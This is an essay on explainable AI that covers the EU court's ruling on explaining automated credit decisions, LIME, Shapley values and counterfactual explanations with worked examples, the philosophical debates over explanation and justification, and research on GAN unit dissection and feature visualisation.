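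The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, and the person must be able to understand which of their data it used. The Court ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It added that a complicated system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. It suggested that, for a credit profile, the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

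The Court held that a company such as D&B, if it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court rather than decide for itself. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and determines how much the person may see. The same applies if the explanation contains other people's personal data. An Austrian law had denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a member state may not decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

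The right covers only decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing and that significantly affect the person. D&B's score could count as such a decision even though it was the phone operator that refused the contract. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court had already held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract.

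Following the 2025 judgment, CK's dispute went back to the court in Vienna, more than five years after the Austrian ruling she was trying to enforce.

### Why-questions and how-questions in the judgment

Zednik claimed that the GDPR lets applicants ask why-questions, such as whether a low income contributed to a refusal, but not what-questions about the system's variables. He excluded how-questions on the same grounds. He also proposed reading "logic" in the regulation as the regularities the system has learned about the world, such as the connection between people's incomes and their repayments.

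The Court's language does not fit this neatly. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), announced that people are entitled to an explanation of "how the decision was taken". The judgment itself refers to the procedure and the functioning of the mechanism, which also sounds like an answer to a how-question. But the explanation the Court wanted CK to receive was not very technical. She should learn which facts about her had counted, which is part of an answer to a why-question, and perhaps what effect a change in those facts would have had. Describing that effect shows how outputs depend on inputs, so in Zednik's scheme it answers a what-question.

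Zednik was largely right that applicants are not entitled to every internal step, but wrong to think that the law does not entitle them to answers to what-questions. He justified the restriction by arguing that the company owns its data structures and processes, whereas the Court rejected a full technical description because the applicant would not understand it. If ownership were decisive, nobody outside the company would be entitled to see the formula. But under the judgment, a supervisory authority or a court can demand the protected information, so an examiner may get an answer to a how-question that the applicant does not get.

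The words "actually applied" also imply that a post hoc explanation giving plausible reasons is not enough if the system did something else. CK had received such an explanation, and the Court held that D&B must explain how the real assessment came out so differently. Applicants can hardly check on their own whether an explanation is faithful to the system. The Vienna court worried that the right would be useless if companies could give false information without anyone finding out. The best protection is probably an examiner who can compare the explanation with the system.

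### LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual explanations

The Court did not recommend a technique. Engineers who want to explain a refusal commonly use LIME, Shapley values or counterfactual explanations.

For a refused applicant, LIME generates many imaginary applicants who differ from the real one in some respects and gets the system's output for each. It then looks for the linear model *g* that best reproduces the outputs of the original system *f*, counting similar applicants more heavily. In symbols, it minimises

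Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

where z runs over the imaginary applicants and π(z) is larger the closer z is to the real one. The engineers report the coefficients of *g* as the importance of income, debt and so on. Because *g* only has to fit nearby cases, the coefficients for one applicant need not hold for another. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, compare this to a straight line that touches a curve at one point and cannot follow it everywhere.

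Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint cost or gain among several people. In an example from Babic and colleagues, Alice and Bob share a taxi that costs $20. If Alice orders it, her ride alone would cost $10, and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob orders it, his ride alone would cost $15 because he has a worse rating, and adding Alice costs another $5. Averaging the two cases gives Alice a share of $7.50 and Bob a share of $12.50, which add up to the fare. Applied to a prediction, the method treats the input features as the passengers and the output as the fare. With 20 features there are over a million combinations, so a technique called SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) approximates the values.

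A counterfactual explanation usually describes the smallest change a search has found to the application that would reverse the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that companies could use such statements to explain decisions under the GDPR without describing how the model works internally.

A small example shows how these techniques differ. Suppose a lender estimates an applicant's risk using only whether their income is low and whether their address history is short. It refuses anyone with a risk of 0.5 or more.

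| Income | Address history | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Long | 0.2 | Approve |
| Low | Long | 0.3 | Approve |
| Ordinary | Short | 0.2 | Approve |
| Low | Short | 0.8 | Refuse |

The refused applicant has a low income and a short address history. To calculate the Shapley values, we start from the baseline of 0.2 and add the two features in both possible orders. Low income raises the risk by 0.1 if it comes first and by 0.6 if it comes second. A short history raises it by nothing if it comes first and by 0.5 if it comes second. Averaging gives

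low income: (0.1 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.35

short address history: (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25

The two values add up to 0.6, the whole difference between the applicant's risk and the baseline.

The risk is high only when both features are present, so changing either one would have reversed the refusal. A longer address history alone would have lowered the risk from 0.8 to 0.3, and changing the income alone would have lowered it to 0.2. A single score for each feature can't show this. An applicant who subtracted the address history's score of 0.25 from 0.8 would get 0.55, and could easily conclude that a longer history would not have been enough.

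LIME's result depends on how much weight each imaginary applicant gets. If all four rows of the table are weighted equally, the coefficients are also 0.35 and 0.25. If the row in which both features differ from the applicant's gets no weight, they are 0.6 and 0.5. The second pair correctly predicts the risk if the applicant changes one feature, but predicts an impossible risk of −0.3 if both change. Two honest engineers could therefore give the applicant different coefficients, and the applicant could not tell what these could be used to predict without knowing how the rows were weighted.

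The lender would have approved the application if the applicant had had either an ordinary income or a long address history. Both counterfactual explanations are true and easy to act on, but an applicant who hears only the first might spend years trying to earn more when staying at the same address would have been enough.

### Refused rather than approved

The Shapley values explain why the risk was 0.8 rather than 0.2, but the applicant wanted to know why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it. Tim Miller, a computer scientist who surveyed research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, argued in 2019 that everyday explanations are usually contrastive in this way. People who ask why something happened have an alternative in mind, often unstated, and expect to hear the few causes that made the difference.

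The right explanation for a refusal depends on which approved applicant the refused one is compared with. If the applicant asks why the lender approved a neighbour with an equally low income, the explanation is the neighbour's longer address history. If the applicant asks about a colleague who also moved recently, it is the colleague's higher income. Both answers are equally correct, so there is no point arguing about which feature was "really" responsible.

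The problem with the scores is worse when two lenders are compared, because their applicants can receive identical scores and need different advice. A second lender also assigns a risk of 0.2 when neither feature is present and 0.8 when both are, but low income alone gives 0.55 and a short address history alone gives 0.45. Each feature adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, and the Shapley values are again 0.35 and 0.25. With this lender, however, a longer address history would not help enough, because the risk would still be 0.55.

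Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2024. Their impossibility theorem covers feature attributions that are *complete*, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and *linear*, meaning the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' scores. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. If the model could be any member of a sufficiently rich class, such as neural networks, no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at a yes-or-no question about what the model would do if a feature changed.

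A coin that lands on "yes" 70% of the time, whatever the truth is, gets 70% of the cases right where the answer is yes and 30% of those where it is no. The two rates add up to 100% however the coin is weighted. According to the theorem, nobody who relies on complete and linear scores can be sure of exceeding that total. This is because a rich class contains models that, much like those of the two lenders, have the same scores but behave differently when someone changes the input.

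This is a result about the worst case. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, summarises it as showing that many popular methods perform no better than random attribution. That is too strong, because the scores may still be informative about a particular model, as they were for the second lender. But an applicant doesn't know which kind of lender is involved. Bilodeau and colleagues' simple remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on changed inputs. This produces a counterfactual explanation, and it is close to what the Court of Justice suggested for CK.

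A lender that can choose among several true counterfactual explanations may leave out the most embarrassing one. If a system used sex as well as income, as CK's may have done, an explanation that mentioned only income could be correct and still conceal discrimination. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, raises a related worry about explanations by example. "With John's age and salary, you would have been approved" is easy to understand, but a company could use it to hide the factors that mattered most. An applicant who wants a loan next year needs to know what she can change, but contesting the refusal may require knowing about factors outside her control. Since the Court was mainly concerned with contesting the decision, a list of achievable changes would often be inadequate.

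### Reasons for a refusal in other laws

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require lenders to tell refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision, in a statement called an adverse-action notice. Lenders can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not exempt them from this duty. The bureau can withdraw such guidance, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation.

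A notice to the applicant in the example could accurately give low income and a short address history as the principal reasons. Under the official commentary on the regulation, lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" would be sufficient. The applicant would then know what to check for errors, but not that a higher income or a longer address history would have been enough on its own for approval. American law thus guarantees a short, partial explanation to everyone whom a lender refuses, whether or not a person was involved in the decision.

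Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also depends less than the GDPR on full automation. It applies when someone uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects a person, and the Act counts most systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk. The person can ask whoever made the decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This would help an applicant whose bank left the final choice to an employee. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

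Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2026. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties are in a different chapter of the Act from Article 86, and it is uncertain how useful the article will be to an applicant until the duties apply.

### Using a model that people can read

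Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should avoid getting into this position. In a widely discussed 2019 article arguing for interpretable models, she pointed out that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the original model and nobody would need the original. She also denied that interpretable models are generally less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features such as income and payment history.

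Rudin's group tested this on credit data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO invited researchers to build a black box from homeowners' credit records and explain it. The group submitted an interpretable model instead. It sorts related items, such as those about late payments, into categories, calculates a risk for each category, and combines these into an overall risk. A user can inspect every step. The group reported that the model was as accurate as neural networks on the same data. A result from one dataset can't establish a general rule, but this one is directly relevant to credit applicants.

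In the two-feature example, an interpretable model could be a single rule that refuses applicants who have both a low income and a short address history. The applicant could work out from this rule everything that the Shapley values left unclear. A realistic model would contain many more conditions, and someone would still have to explain it in plain language. The Court of Justice requires this even when the company can hand over the formula. An interpretable model would not have solved CK's problem either, since a company can also keep a simple formula secret, and may be keener to do so because competitors could copy it easily.

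Babic and colleagues also favour interpretable models for critical decisions, but doubt that such models can replace black boxes everywhere. It can be hard to find a simple model that performs as well as a complex one, especially for text and images, and sometimes none may exist. In those cases, they see little value in post hoc explanations, which Babic and Cohen had earlier called "fool's gold". They regard the output of LIME and SHAP as an after-the-fact rationalisation that fits the decision without revealing what produced it.

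The philosopher Will Fleisher has replied that this objection would also condemn much of science. Scientists often learn from models that they know to be false in some respects. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract each other. Its predictions are only roughly right, and only under certain conditions, but students who learn it do come to understand something about gases. Fleisher calls such deliberate falsehoods idealisations and argues that LIME uses them in the same way:

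- They simplify. A person can follow a linear model but not the network it stands in for.
- They mark what makes little difference. Setting a feature's importance to zero is usually false, strictly speaking, but it directs attention to the features that matter more.
- They isolate a pattern that someone cares about. LIME concentrates on small changes to an application, and an applicant can use information about a modest rise in income better than information about an enormous one.

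So an explanation can provide understanding even if it works differently from the system and disagrees with some of its outputs. The example partly supports Fleisher. The LIME coefficients of 0.6 and 0.5 come from a false model that predicts an impossible risk in one case, but anyone who only wants to know the effect of a single change can rely on them. Oh similarly defends post hoc explanations in science, arguing that approximations can justify conclusions if researchers state their limits and test them. Oh adds that people trust human experts, even though experts often reconstruct their reasoning afterwards.

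But physicists know when the ideal gas law breaks down and can check its predictions independently. An applicant usually can't tell when an explanation is wrong or check it independently. Fleisher admits that different explanation techniques often disagree about which features mattered, and that people can manipulate some of the techniques. Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with classifiers that discriminated by race or gender against real people but not in the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate. The explanations then cited harmless features. Fleisher has a good answer to the claim that simplified explanations can never provide understanding, but it doesn't establish whether a particular explanation does, and a lender that expects a lawsuit is not the best party to judge that.

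### Whose values the explanation leaves out

Kasirzadeh has a different objection to schemes like Zednik's, which match techniques to people's questions. She argues that they cover only what people need to know, whereas the quality of an explanation also depends on social and ethical values. Her example is Nora, a competent applicant whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Suppose the explanation is that Nora is a woman. This is true, and Nora understands it, but Kasirzadeh thinks it is not a good explanation because the system should not have used gender at all.

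This seems to confuse the quality of the explanation with that of the decision. Nora has good reason to reject the decision, but the explanation is what she needs to contest it. Zednik could say the explanation succeeds *because* it reveals something objectionable.

Kasirzadeh is more persuasive about what explanations usually omit. She points out that LIME, heatmaps and similar techniques explain an output by the features of one case and leave out the decisions people made in designing the system. She therefore adds explanations of design, which cover the choice and measurement of features, the composition of the training data, and the mathematical objective. For example, the designers of a system for allocating healthcare used the predicted cost of care to measure how much patients would benefit from it, which put Black patients at a disadvantage. A list of the features that affected one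 patient's result would not reveal that the system was predicting cost instead of benefit.

CK could have asked a similar question. Knowing that D&B had given certain data equal weight, she might still have wondered why a person's sex or address should affect a phone contract, and why equal weights were appropriate. None of Zednik's four questions quite covers this. The answer to a why-question could be that people at some addresses repay less often, but that would not settle whether it is fair to count this against someone who has always paid her bills.

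Kasirzadeh also objects that Zednik's six roles leave out ethicists, social scientists, policymakers and others who assess systems critically, a group she calls "normativity thinkers". Some of them could count as examiners, but Zednik's examiners mostly check systems against existing rules, while a philosopher or a legislator may be asking what the rules should be. Adding a seventh role would be easy, but it would be harder to say when an explanation succeeds for these people, since they disagree about values. Kasirzadeh offers a way to organise their discussion, not a test for explanations.

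### Justification instead of explanation

Babic and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion, that people affected by automated decisions need "a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation". They explicitly include loan applicants.

Babic and colleagues rely on a distinction from the philosophy of action. A *motivating reason* is what moved someone to act, while a *normative reason* counts in favour of the act, whether or not it moved anybody. In their example, John gives blood because he wants to find out whether he has a contagious disease and knows the blood service will test for it. This explains his act but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. Post hoc explanations are supposed to give something like a motivating reason for the machine's output, and Babic and colleagues think these explanations fail to do so. A justification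 only has to give good normative reasons, which people can assess without knowing what happened inside the system.

Babic and colleagues draw a comparison with the courts, where an appeal judge in the United States examines the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and does not ordinarily speculate about what else may have influenced it. They argue that an automated decision would similarly be justified if there were an acceptable enough ethical case for how the system's use distributes expected benefits and harms. That case could rest on the process, the outcomes or both. They deliberately leave open which moral theory should be used to judge this, and are sceptical about automating the answer.

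They are right that an explanation does not make a decision fair. They imagine a transparent algorithm that allocates organs sensibly, except that it lowers the chances of patients who drive red sports cars. Understanding this algorithm would reduce people's trust in it. But the example also shows why explanations are useful, because people would have kept trusting the algorithm if nobody had told them about the cars.

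Their main example has a similar difficulty. An algorithm ranks 100 patients waiting for kidneys, and it puts all 50 white patients, who are older and in poor health, ahead of the 50 Black patients, who are young and healthy. Babic and colleagues find this order hard to justify, but say it might be acceptable if it came from a fair random process. Checking that would require finding out how the algorithm produced the order, so the justification depends on an explanation.

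The comparison with judges is also weaker for lenders. A judge must publish reasons and is bound by them, at least in principle, in later cases. A lender that only had to give an acceptable reason could find one for almost any refusal. It could cite the applicant's low income, for instance, even if the system had refused her because of her place of birth. Fleisher points out that such a reason justifies a refusal only if it led to the refusal. The Court of Justice took a similar view when it required companies to explain the principles they had actually applied.

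The two rights therefore seem to complement each other. A regulator can examine the pattern of refusals across thousands of applicants and ask the lender to justify it, without needing an explanation of any single case. An applicant who wants to contest one refusal needs to know what it was based on before she can judge whether it was justified.

### What people in the training data can learn

Under European law, a data subject is anyone whose personal data a company processes, so CK was one. Zednik uses the term more narrowly, for the earlier applicants whose records trained the system, and the judgment helps them much less.

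Zednik thinks the GDPR lets earlier borrowers whose records helped to train the system find out which personal information it represents, but not how it represents or manipulates that information. The Court of Justice confirmed that people can obtain the data a company holds about them, check that it is correct and lawfully processed, and have it corrected or, in some circumstances, erased. The right to an explanation, however, comes from the provision on automated decisions. An earlier borrower is not the subject of the decisions the system makes about others, so she probably has no right to ask what it learned from her record.

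She could not learn this from the usual techniques for explaining refusals either. One could calculate Shapley values for training records instead of features, by retraining the system with and without each record and comparing the results. That would take an enormous amount of computing for a large system, and a single record among millions would usually make very little difference. Kasirzadeh's explanations of training data are more practical because they concern the collection as a whole. For instance, if a hiring system had learned only from records of people under 24, this would help explain how it treated older applicants. People whose records were in the collection could also object to their use.

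Other data subjects may also have reason to oppose an applicant's request. The Vienna court's expert wanted a year's worth of other people's scores so that CK could check D&B's explanation. Those people were not part of the dispute and had their own right to data protection. The Court of Justice decided that such information should go to the authority or court, which can then judge how much of it the applicant needs to see.

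## Units that draw trees in an image generator

Unlike refused applicants, the engineers who build a system often ask how-questions about it. Zednik's example of a well-answered how-question comes from research on networks that generate pictures. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for the units responsible for trees, doors and other objects, then switched those units on and off. They were in the position of creators, who want to know how a network composes a scene and how to repair the network when its pictures go wrong.

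A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator network, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a discriminator network, which learns to tell generated images from real photographs. Training adjusts the generator until its images are hard to distinguish from photographs. Bau and colleagues studied generators trained on photographs of a single kind of scene, such as churches or bedrooms, without labels for the objects in them. A church generator still draws doors on buildings and not on trees. The researchers wanted to know whether it contains internal variables for doors and trees, and whether these variables cause the objects to appear or only correlate with them.

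### Matching units to objects

In these generators, each unit produces a grid of activations, with one number for each region of the picture. The fourth layer, which the researchers examined most closely, has 512 units with grids of 8 by 8. To find out whether a unit had anything to do with trees, they made two maps of the same picture:

1. They enlarged the unit's grid to the size of the picture and marked every place where the activation exceeded a threshold.
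2. They marked every tree in the finished picture with a segmentation model, a separate network that labels each pixel with the object it belongs to.

They then divided the area marked on both maps by the area marked on at least one of them, a measure called intersection over union, which equals 1 when the maps match exactly. If the unit's map covers 40 pixels, the trees cover 50, and 30 pixels are in both, the score is 30 / (40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5.

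The researchers did this for every kind of object the segmentation model could recognise, and gave each unit the label that fitted best. In a generator of dining-room images, one unit matched tables with a score of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewing angle. But a score just above 0.05 could count as a match. If the two areas are equally large, a score of 0.05 means that only about a tenth of each overlaps the other.

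To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the pictures that most strongly activated each of 512 units in a living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. The automatic method had a confident label for 154 of these, and most raters accepted 149 of those labels. The labels are therefore usually sensible where people see a pattern, but people did not agree on a word for the other 311 units.

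### Switching the units on and off

A unit can be active wherever there are trees without causing them. To test this, the researchers forced a set of units to zero, let the rest of the generator run as usual, and measured how much of the picture still showed trees. They also forced the units to a high value to see whether trees appeared. The difference between the two results, averaged over many pictures and places, is the set's average causal effect on trees.

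In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) took a network that generates pictures of churches and switched off the 20 units that best matched trees. This removed 53.3% of the tree pixels in 10,000 generated pictures. The buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where the trees had been. The researchers concluded that the generator had computed parts of the building that the finished picture didn't show. The later layers may instead fill the gap with plausible brickwork once the tree signal is gone.

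Some objects were harder to remove than others. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most people, curtains and windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows in bedrooms were just as hard to remove as those tables and chairs. Bau and colleagues suggest that a generator has no alternative to objects that appear in nearly every example. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

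The researchers also used the method to repair generated pictures that had artefacts, such as patches of texture where there should be none. They looked through the ten pictures that most activated each of the 512 units, and in about ten minutes found 20 units whose pictures had obvious flaws. They switched these units off and compared the new pictures with the old ones using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones, so lower is better. They also asked people whether the changed picture looked more realistic than the original.

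| Pictures | FID | People preferring the changed picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artefact units off | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units off | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The comparison with random units shows that the choice of units mattered. But the researchers calculated the FID on pictures that strongly activated the artefact units, so these pictures had more flaws to repair than the generator's average output. An automatic search, which ranked units by the FID of the pictures that activated them most, found only 10 of the 20 artefact units that people had picked.

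### The three conditions for a feature detector

Zednik calls a variable inside a network a feature detector if it is sensitive (it responds reliably when the feature is present), relatively unique (no other variables are similarly sensitive to that feature), and causally effective (it significantly influences the output). The variable can be one unit or a small cluster of units. Zednik notes that units in a GAN are strictly speaking feature *generators*, because they are active before the picture exists.

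The generators meet the first condition only partly. In a generator of kitchen pictures, Bau and colleagues used one window unit to predict whether a picture would contain a large window. They were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the generator also drew windows in some pictures when this unit was inactive.

Other units can apparently draw windows too, which is also a problem for uniqueness. In one layer of the dining-room generator, Bau and colleagues found 31 units that matched tables or parts of tables, and in one layer of the living-room generator they found 65 that matched sofas, so no single unit is unique in these cases. A cluster comes closer to being unique, but almost half of the tree pixels remained after the researchers switched off the 20 best tree units, so even that cluster was not solely responsible for trees.

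The evidence is strongest for causal effectiveness. When the researchers switched off the tree units, fewer trees appeared, while other objects remained. A heatmap alone could not have shown this.

Units in classifiers, which do detect features, had been more controversial. Ari Morcos and colleagues suggested in 2018 that units with easily understood features matter less to a network than others. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes one reason for such doubts: removing units selective for one category did not seem to reduce overall accuracy more than removing other units did.

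Bau and colleagues showed that removing a few units can make a classifier much worse at recognizing one kind of scene while barely changing its overall accuracy. The classifier they examined sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and it could distinguish ski resorts from everything else with 81.4% accuracy. Removing the four most important units for this task from the last convolutional layer, which matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced that to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important reduced it to 53.5%, close to guessing, while overall accuracy fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492 in the layer, the classifier still got 77.7% right on ski resorts.

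### Which how-questions the study answers

Creators who know which units draw an object can edit images as well as remove artefacts. Bau and colleagues built a painting program whose brushes add or erase whole objects. When someone paints a dome over a church steeple, the program activates 20 dome units at that place, and the generator fits a dome to the building.

The researchers also used the units to explain a failure. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can cause a classifier to mislabel it. In one case, the classifier labelled an altered photograph of a ski resort "bedroom". The changes had reduced the activity of the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and increased the activity of units for beds, heads and sofas in places where the photograph showed none. An engineer could learn from this which internal states had gone wrong, which a drop in accuracy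 would not reveal.

Answering Zednik's how-question also requires describing the steps between the states, which the study does less completely. Bau and colleagues forced 20 door units on at different places in pictures of churches. This produced a door on buildings, with a size, colour and style that suited the wall, but usually produced nothing in the sky or on trees. They traced the effect through the later layers and found that it grew until about the twelfth layer and was larger on buildings than near trees and sky. They could not explain how the generator suppresses a door in the sky. In Davies and Khakzar's terms, Bau and colleagues had interpreted some of the representations but not the operations on them.

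### When the answer also says where

Finding a feature detector can also answer a where-question. Zednik describes a network whose detectors involve only a few units and run on a neuromorphic chip, where particular components implement particular units. An engineer could then remove a feature by replacing the right component, or identify which part to upgrade if the system is too slow.

The study of generators does not provide such an answer. On an ordinary processor, the same circuits calculate many units in turn, so no part of the chip is responsible for trees. Even a neuromorphic chip might not have a compact tree component. If it had a separate circuit for each unit at each position in the 8-by-8 grid, 20 tree units would occupy 20 × 64 = 1,280 circuits, which could be far apart. Zednik mentions that brain researchers have the same difficulty, since the steps in a model of the mind seldom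 correspond one-to-one to parts of the brain.

Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, uses "localisation" more broadly than Zednik, to mean linking an operation to the component that performs it, which can be a neuron, layer or circuit inside the network. By that standard, the tree units are already localised in the fourth layer. This is useful to a programmer who wants to edit the network, but an engineer who has to repair the hardware, or recover data from a wrecked car, needs localisation in Zednik's narrower sense.

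### Searching for the picture that most excites a unit

The method of Bau and colleagues can only find features that the segmentation model has a label for. One unit in the living-room generator consistently produced white bars at the top and bottom of the picture, but it got no confident label because the segmentation model had no category for such shapes.

Feature visualisation takes a network that processes images, such as a classifier, and searches for the input that activates a chosen unit most strongly. It does not need a list of labels. The resulting picture is meant to show what the unit responds to in general, whereas a heatmap concerns one image and one output. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the technique in 2009, and Chris Olah and colleagues popularised it in 2017.

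The search resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. It usually starts from random noise. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the basic step as

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

where x is the image, f(x) is the unit's activation, and η sets the size of the step. Each step changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. The search may stop at a local peak, so it does not always find the strongest input.

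This simple version produces pictures that look like noise. Researchers therefore maximise f(x) − λR(x), where R(x) measures how unnatural the picture looks and λ sets the weight of that penalty. They also shift and rotate the picture slightly during the search.

Suppose a unit's activation is 3p − 2q, where p and q are the values of two neighbouring pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If both start at 0.5, the activation is 0.5. A gradient step with η = 0.1 raises p by 0.3 and lowers q by 0.2, which increases the activation to 1.8. The search ends with p white and q black, where the activation is 3. Suppose the researchers then discourage harsh contrasts by subtracting 2(p − q)² from the activation and maximising the result. The best picture now has p = 1 and q = 0.5, and the unit's activation is 2. This smoother picture depends partly on what activates the unit and partly on the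 researchers' idea of what a picture should look like.

### Whether people learn from these pictures

Someone who understands what a unit responds to should be able to predict its response to a new photograph. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), using GoogLeNet, an image classifier that many researchers had studied with feature visualisation. Participants saw some pictures that activated a unit very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more.

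With synthetic pictures, people chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with about 50% when they had no pictures to go by. They did better still, at 92%, with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. With the photographs, people were also more confident and, on correct answers, almost four seconds faster. Experts did no better than laypeople, and units that researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones.

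The test also consists of photographs, which arguably gives photographs an unfair advantage as examples. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a network treats natural images. A more serious limitation is that the test used the photographs with the most extreme activations, which made it as easy as possible. The experiments were also small, with 10 and 23 participants.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) describes a harder task, in which people predicted how covering part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's activation. They were right 68% of the time with synthetic pictures and 60% without any. Simpler kinds of example helped about as much. People can evidently guess a good deal about these effects from general knowledge, and the synthetic pictures add little.

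In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine networks and found none easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and one of the oldest. Larger networks could have been easier to understand because they have room for more units that each respond to a single feature. The networks had from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had learned from about a million images and others from 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. Photographs were again more helpful than synthetic pictures. The researchers couldn't test the largest vision model of the time, which had 22 billion parameters, because its developers had not released the weights.

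They also made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by choosing test photographs from near the ends of the activation range instead of the very ends. People then did little better than guessing with synthetic pictures, and their performance with natural examples also fell sharply. This is probably the most damaging result for feature visualisation, because most photographs a network processes do not produce extreme activation in a given unit.

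Newer methods produce clearer pictures. In a study reported in *VITAL* (2025), 58 people rated how well a picture fitted a word, compared pictures with photographs that activated the same unit, and described pictures in their own words. They found the new method's pictures easier to understand than those from earlier methods. This is real progress, because an engineer examining an unfamiliar unit has much the same task as someone naming a picture without hints. However, a picture that is easy to name can still misrepresent the unit.

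### Why a maximum says little about the rest

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations show something unrelated, while its behaviour on ordinary photographs hardly changes. An examiner who receives a network from a company with something to hide should therefore not rely on these visualisations.

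Most engineers work with networks that nobody has tampered with, so the researchers also tested an ordinary GoogLeNet. They generated a visualisation for each of the final units, which each stand for one category. If the visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. The researchers measured this similarity on a scale where 1 meant as similar as two photographs from the same category, and 0 meant as similar as photographs from different categories. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and the scores rose only in the last third.

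Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because a drawing of a cat can have different colours and textures from a photograph. But the difference continued into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. The network reached the same final answer largely through different internal steps, so the visualisation was a poor guide to how it processes photographs.

The researchers proved that a better search alone can't solve the problem, because the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest activations don't determine its activation on other inputs. The two-pixel unit from before, with activation 3p − 2q, has its maximum of 3 when p is white and q is black, and its minimum of −2 when the colours are reversed. A second unit, with activation p − 4q + 2, reaches the same maximum and minimum on the same two pictures. If both pixels are black, the first unit's activation is 0, which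 is closer to its minimum, and the second unit's is 2, which is closer to its maximum. Someone who had only the visualisations could not tell the units apart, so they would have to make the same prediction for both and would be wrong about one.

Geirhos and colleagues showed that this holds for neural networks in general unless one already knows a lot about the function. Like the theorem about feature attributions by Bilodeau, who was also one of these researchers, their result concerns what anyone can guarantee. It doesn't imply that visualisations are always useless, and people in the easiest experiments did learn something from them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always alongside other evidence such as real photographs. Boge and Mosig gave similar advice about heatmaps.

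### Units that respond to several unrelated things

One unit in *GAN Dissection* also had strongest responses that differed from the rest. People who saw the 20 pictures that most activated it called it a "sofa" unit. The automatic method, which used 1,000 pictures, labelled it "ceiling" because it was active on ceilings far more often. Both labels were reasonable, but a visualisation of the unit's strongest response might have shown only a sofa.

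Researchers call a unit *polysemantic* if several unrelated things activate it strongly. Such units are a problem for Zednik's conditions. Suppose a unit responds equally to dogs and bridges, and the network can still tell the two apart. Then at least one other unit must respond differently to them, and the network has to use both units to recognise a dog. The first unit is therefore not the only one that carries the relevant information. Switching it off would not isolate its role in recognising dogs either, because that would also affect how the network responds to bridges.

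A network can represent more features than it has units if each feature activates several units. For example, four units form six different pairs, so they can represent six features if each feature activates a different pair. Each unit then responds to three of the features, and a feature is identified by the pattern over several units, which is called a distributed representation. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments assume that each feature has its own unit. People did better than chance, so the assumption isn't entirely wrong, but many units may have made little sense to them because it is partly wrong.

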